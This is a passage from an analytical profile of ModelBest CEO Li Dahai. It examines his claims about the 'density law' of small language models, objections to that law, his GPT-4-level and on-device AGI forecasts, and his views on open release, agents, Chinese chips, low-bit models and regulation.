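Li's main public argument for small models is the density law, which Xiao, Cai and colleagues introduced in *Densing Law of LLMs* in December 2024. Li is not among the paper's ten authors. Five of them, including Zeng Guoyang, worked at ModelBest, and the other five, including Liu Zhiyuan, gave Tsinghua as their institution.

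Density is a measure of how much ability a model has for its size:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. For example, MiniCPM-3-4B has 4 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so a reference model would need about 12 billion parameters to match it.

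Nobody had a full set of reference models of every size, so the researchers estimated the effective parameters in steps:

1. They trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on MiniCPM's training text. They then measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicted the correct answers to test questions. This gave them a curve, L = aN⁻ᵅ + bD⁻ᵝ, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text.
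2. The small models mostly scored no better than guessing on the tests themselves. The researchers therefore used larger, well-trained MiniCPM-3 models to fit a second, S-shaped curve that links loss to test score.
3. For each model they wanted to rate, they ran both curves backwards, from its score to a loss and from the loss to a number of parameters. They assumed that the reference model had trained on 1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text).

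They rated 29 open models this way, using five common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Meta's Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of late 2024 reached about 3. The highest density achieved by any model rose exponentially, doubling every 3.3 months according to the paper's summary and slightly faster, every 95 days, according to its detailed calculation. When density doubles, a model needs half as many parameters to get the same scores.

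*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. It covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*. The university names the open-source community OpenBMB as its partner in the work and does not mention ModelBest.

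In February 2024, Li said that ModelBest's new 2-billion-parameter model performed almost as well as Mistral-7B, a French model about three times its size (Cheng, 2024, *ModelBest launches new AI large model*). Xiao and colleagues later used the same two models in their paper as their example of the law.

He has since simplified the law in ways that make it sound stronger. At the Beijing motor show in April 2026, he told 李文瑶 that the ability of a model of a given size doubles every 3.5 months. Under the law, the number of parameters a reference model would need to match such a model doubles in that time, but doubling a model's parameters usually raises its test scores by much less than double.

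Li also said that density grows five times as fast as chips improve under Moore's law. That is right if chips double in power every 18 months, a common version of the law. Xiao and colleagues use a slower rate, a doubling every 2.1 years for the same price, which would make density growth about seven times as fast.

### Objections to the law

The best-supported objection is that small models are not getting better at remembering facts. Bojie Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as the year in which a little-known university opened. Better training can teach a model to reason with fewer parameters, but it cannot help a model work out an arbitrary date, so the model has to store it. That takes about nine bits even if the model can already narrow the date to a few centuries. Earlier research suggests that a model can store only about two to four bits of facts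 per parameter.

If factual memory followed the density law, models of the same size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month on these questions. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Bojie Li found a gain of 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

His paper has serious faults. Benjamin and Lawrence examined it in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* because its code seemed hastily generated by AI. They found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code didn't score models the way the paper described. But the finding about facts held up in every check they made, including controls for which company had built each model.

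Benjamin and Lawrence still reject Bojie Li's claim to have falsified the density law, saying the law was never meant to cover the recall of facts. Their objection is mostly fair. One of the five tests behind the law does measure knowledge, but through multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, which are much easier to learn than the founding dates of obscure institutions.

The objection is more damaging to Li's version because he often calls it the law of "knowledge density", and knowledge in the everyday sense is the part that has not become denser. A small model can therefore operate a car's controls very well but answer obscure questions poorly without an internet connection. ModelBest's car system partly avoids this problem by using a cloud model to search for outside information.

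A second objection is that the law is based on parameter counts and leaves out the computing power used in training. Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether density has risen simply because developers use more and more computing power to train small models. Xiao and colleagues accept much of this, since they attribute the rise largely to more and better training text. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, but the method compares both with a reference model trained on 1 trillion. Longer training alone can therefore raise a model's density.

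This matters more to ModelBest's investors than to its customers. A customer such as a carmaker cares about the cost of running a model, which depends heavily on the model's size. Investors also pay for training, and the law does not imply that training gets cheaper.

Benjamin and Lawrence also criticise the small in-house reference models and the statistics, but not in detail. Xiao and colleagues themselves warn that some models were trained on test questions, which inflates their scores. Small models are generally getting better, but the exact doubling time depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

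### The GPT-4 forecast

In 2024 Li predicted that on-device models would reach the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by the end of 2026. At a Beijing conference in June 2026 he said they had already done so, according to 网易's *对话面壁CEO李大海* (2026). He cited MiniCPM-5 1B, a new ModelBest model with 1 billion parameters, which scored 17.6 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. He said GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored only a few tenths of a point higher.

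Li also presented this as support for the density law. He put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters. Going from 200 billion to 1 billion takes 7.6 halvings, or about 27 months at 3.5 months each. The actual gap was about 25 months, so progress was slightly faster than the law implies.

The calculation's weak point is GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has never published. Bojie Li's method put it at 720 billion parameters, although Benjamin and Lawrence showed that such estimates are unreliable. Li Dahai's original forecast was also about GPT-4, which Cheng put at 1.7 trillion parameters, also unconfirmed. The table repeats the calculation for each size.

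| Older model and assumed size | Halvings to reach 1 billion | Months expected at 3.5 per halving | Months from release to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 200 billion | 7.6 | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-4o, 720 billion | 9.5 | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4, 1.7 trillion | 10.7 | 38 | 39 |

The last row assumes that a model as good as GPT-4o is at least as good as GPT-4. For any of these sizes, progress was close to the law's pace or faster.

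This is weaker support for the law than it looks, because the law describes the densest models at each date and the calculation treats GPT-4o as one of them. Very large models are often less dense than the best small ones, as Xiao and colleagues found with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1. If the same was true of GPT-4o, a much smaller model could already have matched it in 2024, and part of the 200-fold gap does not reflect progress since then.

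The index score is good evidence that a very small model can now match GPT-4o on average across a particular set of tests. The two may still differ on individual tasks, because the score combines several tests and a strength in one can hide a weakness in another. Given Bojie Li's results, MiniCPM-5 1B very probably stores far fewer facts than GPT-4o and must offset this with better results elsewhere in the index. A score of 17.6 is also near the bottom of the scale, where both models fail most questions and a few lucky or unlucky answers matter more.

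The score also doesn't measure much of what matters on a device, such as speed, heat and battery use. Li's forecast came true about six months early on the measure he chose. But "GPT-4 level" is vague, and some other measures he could have chosen would probably have given a less favourable result.

### General intelligence on devices

In July 2026 Li told Huang that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive on devices within three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but definitions vary widely, and Li gave none in the interview, which makes the forecast hard to test.

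Li expected AGI to reach devices later than the cloud, because devices have limited hardware and developers need extra time to fit a model to each product and chip. He did not say how much later.

If the first AGI in the cloud had 1 trillion parameters and a phone could run 4 billion, the density law implies that AGI would reach the phone roughly 28 months later, after the required parameter count had halved about eight times. Li's dates for devices would then put AGI in the cloud between early 2027 and early 2029. Li did not make this calculation, and it is probably too optimistic, because general intelligence presumably requires a lot of the factual knowledge that small models lack.

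Li expects that in the longer term, cloud models will mainly serve the digital world and on-device models the physical one. He argues that a device that senses and acts on its surroundings needs its own intelligence. The staff letter he signed in August 2026 goes further, describing devices as the main battleground of the age of general intelligence.

He also made a more concrete forecast about phones, one that would greatly benefit ModelBest if it came true. He compared phones to the mobile internet of 2012 and 2013, and said they may end up with a split similar to the one in automated driving, where outside suppliers now provide about 70% of the technology and carmakers develop the other 30% themselves.

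### Open release and technology exports

Li defends open release mainly as a cheap way to find customers. A company's engineers can download a model and test it before anyone negotiates a contract. If it works, they have results to show their managers, which makes a sale more likely. The argument would be weaker for a company that sold access to a single large model, since customers could run the free version instead. ModelBest avoids this problem because it charges for fitting models to devices.

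When asked whether releasing models openly trains competitors, Li said the effect was not substantial because ModelBest's real advantages lay "below the iceberg's surface". The Llama3-V dispute is consistent with this view, since the students could copy a finished model in days, but copying it did not enable them to train its successor or adapt it to a car's chip.

ModelBest also promotes its openness abroad. In November, the press release service PR Newswire distributed *ModelBest opening up access to AI technology on an international scale* (2026), a China Daily report from Lisbon.

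Li said in June 2026 that a Chinese AI company can control its core technology and still cooperate with foreign partners, but that cooperation does not mean giving away all its technology. He added that ModelBest would follow the government's guidance on technology exports in its work overseas. He did not say which technology he would keep back.

Li said ModelBest and its partners adapt the product for cars sold abroad to local languages, road conditions, laws and privacy rules. An on-device model has an advantage because it can process cabin recordings without sending them to another country.

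### Agents and Chinese chips

Li is more cautious about agents than about model progress. Asked in June 2026 what was wrong with them, he said there were problems everywhere but that agents were improving quickly. ModelBest had used agents to assist judges since 2024. But he thought it was too much to expect an agent to work unsupervised, finish every task and take full responsibility for the result.

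Li expects agents to split their work between the device and the cloud. The device would keep track of what the user has said and done so far and handle many of the frequent requests, and the cloud would do the rest. He drew a comparison with cloud gaming, which has struggled partly because players notice every delay. He argued that people would be just as impatient with a phone that paused before responding.

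Li thought the combination of model and chip had become the main obstacle to on-device AI. Several Chinese companies were preparing chips that compute inside the memory, which saves the time and energy of moving data. Li expected many more uses once these chips were ready. He thought model developers might even make their own chips in the distant future.

ModelBest also shrinks its models by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Li put the practical limit at about 1.58 bits, which is enough for a parameter to take one of three values. A model with 1 billion parameters would then need about 0.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2 gigabytes at the common 16 bits. Using fewer bits probably makes the problem with facts worse, since a parameter cannot store more information than it has bits.

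Chinese developers had mostly trained models on Nvidia chips and used domestic ones to run them. Li said training began to move to domestic chips in 2026, but that the software for those chips still had a lot of catching up to do and model developers could not do all the work without more help from the chip makers. ModelBest was working with FlagOS, a project led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to build common software for different chips.

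His colleague Li Yuxuan, who heads AI infrastructure at ModelBest, explained that training needs more precise calculations than running a finished model. A chip that has only been used to run finished models can therefore produce unexpected errors in training. ModelBest first trains small models on Huawei chips and compares the results with those from Nvidia chips before training larger ones.

Li Yuxuan also corrected a misunderstanding about an earlier claim of 95% training efficiency on Huawei chips. The figure compares training for very low-bit models with ordinary training, both on Huawei's platform. It does not mean Huawei's chips are 95% as good as Nvidia's.

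### Safety and regulation

In his interviews with 黄 and 李文瑶, Li discussed privacy, reliability and compliance rather than dangers from AI itself. Privacy and reliability are safety benefits but also selling points for his product.

Li's comments on regulation were mainly about the market. He took the July 2026 register of phone AI services as a sign that the age of AI phones had arrived in China and worldwide. He said the industry now cared less about who could build a model and more about who could make one work on a phone. He did not discuss whether the registration rules were strict enough or what they should require.

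It is unclear from these remarks what Li thinks about wider risks, such as criminals misusing AI or people losing control of it. His views on misuse would be especially relevant because ModelBest releases its models openly and cannot monitor or recall copies that people have downloaded.
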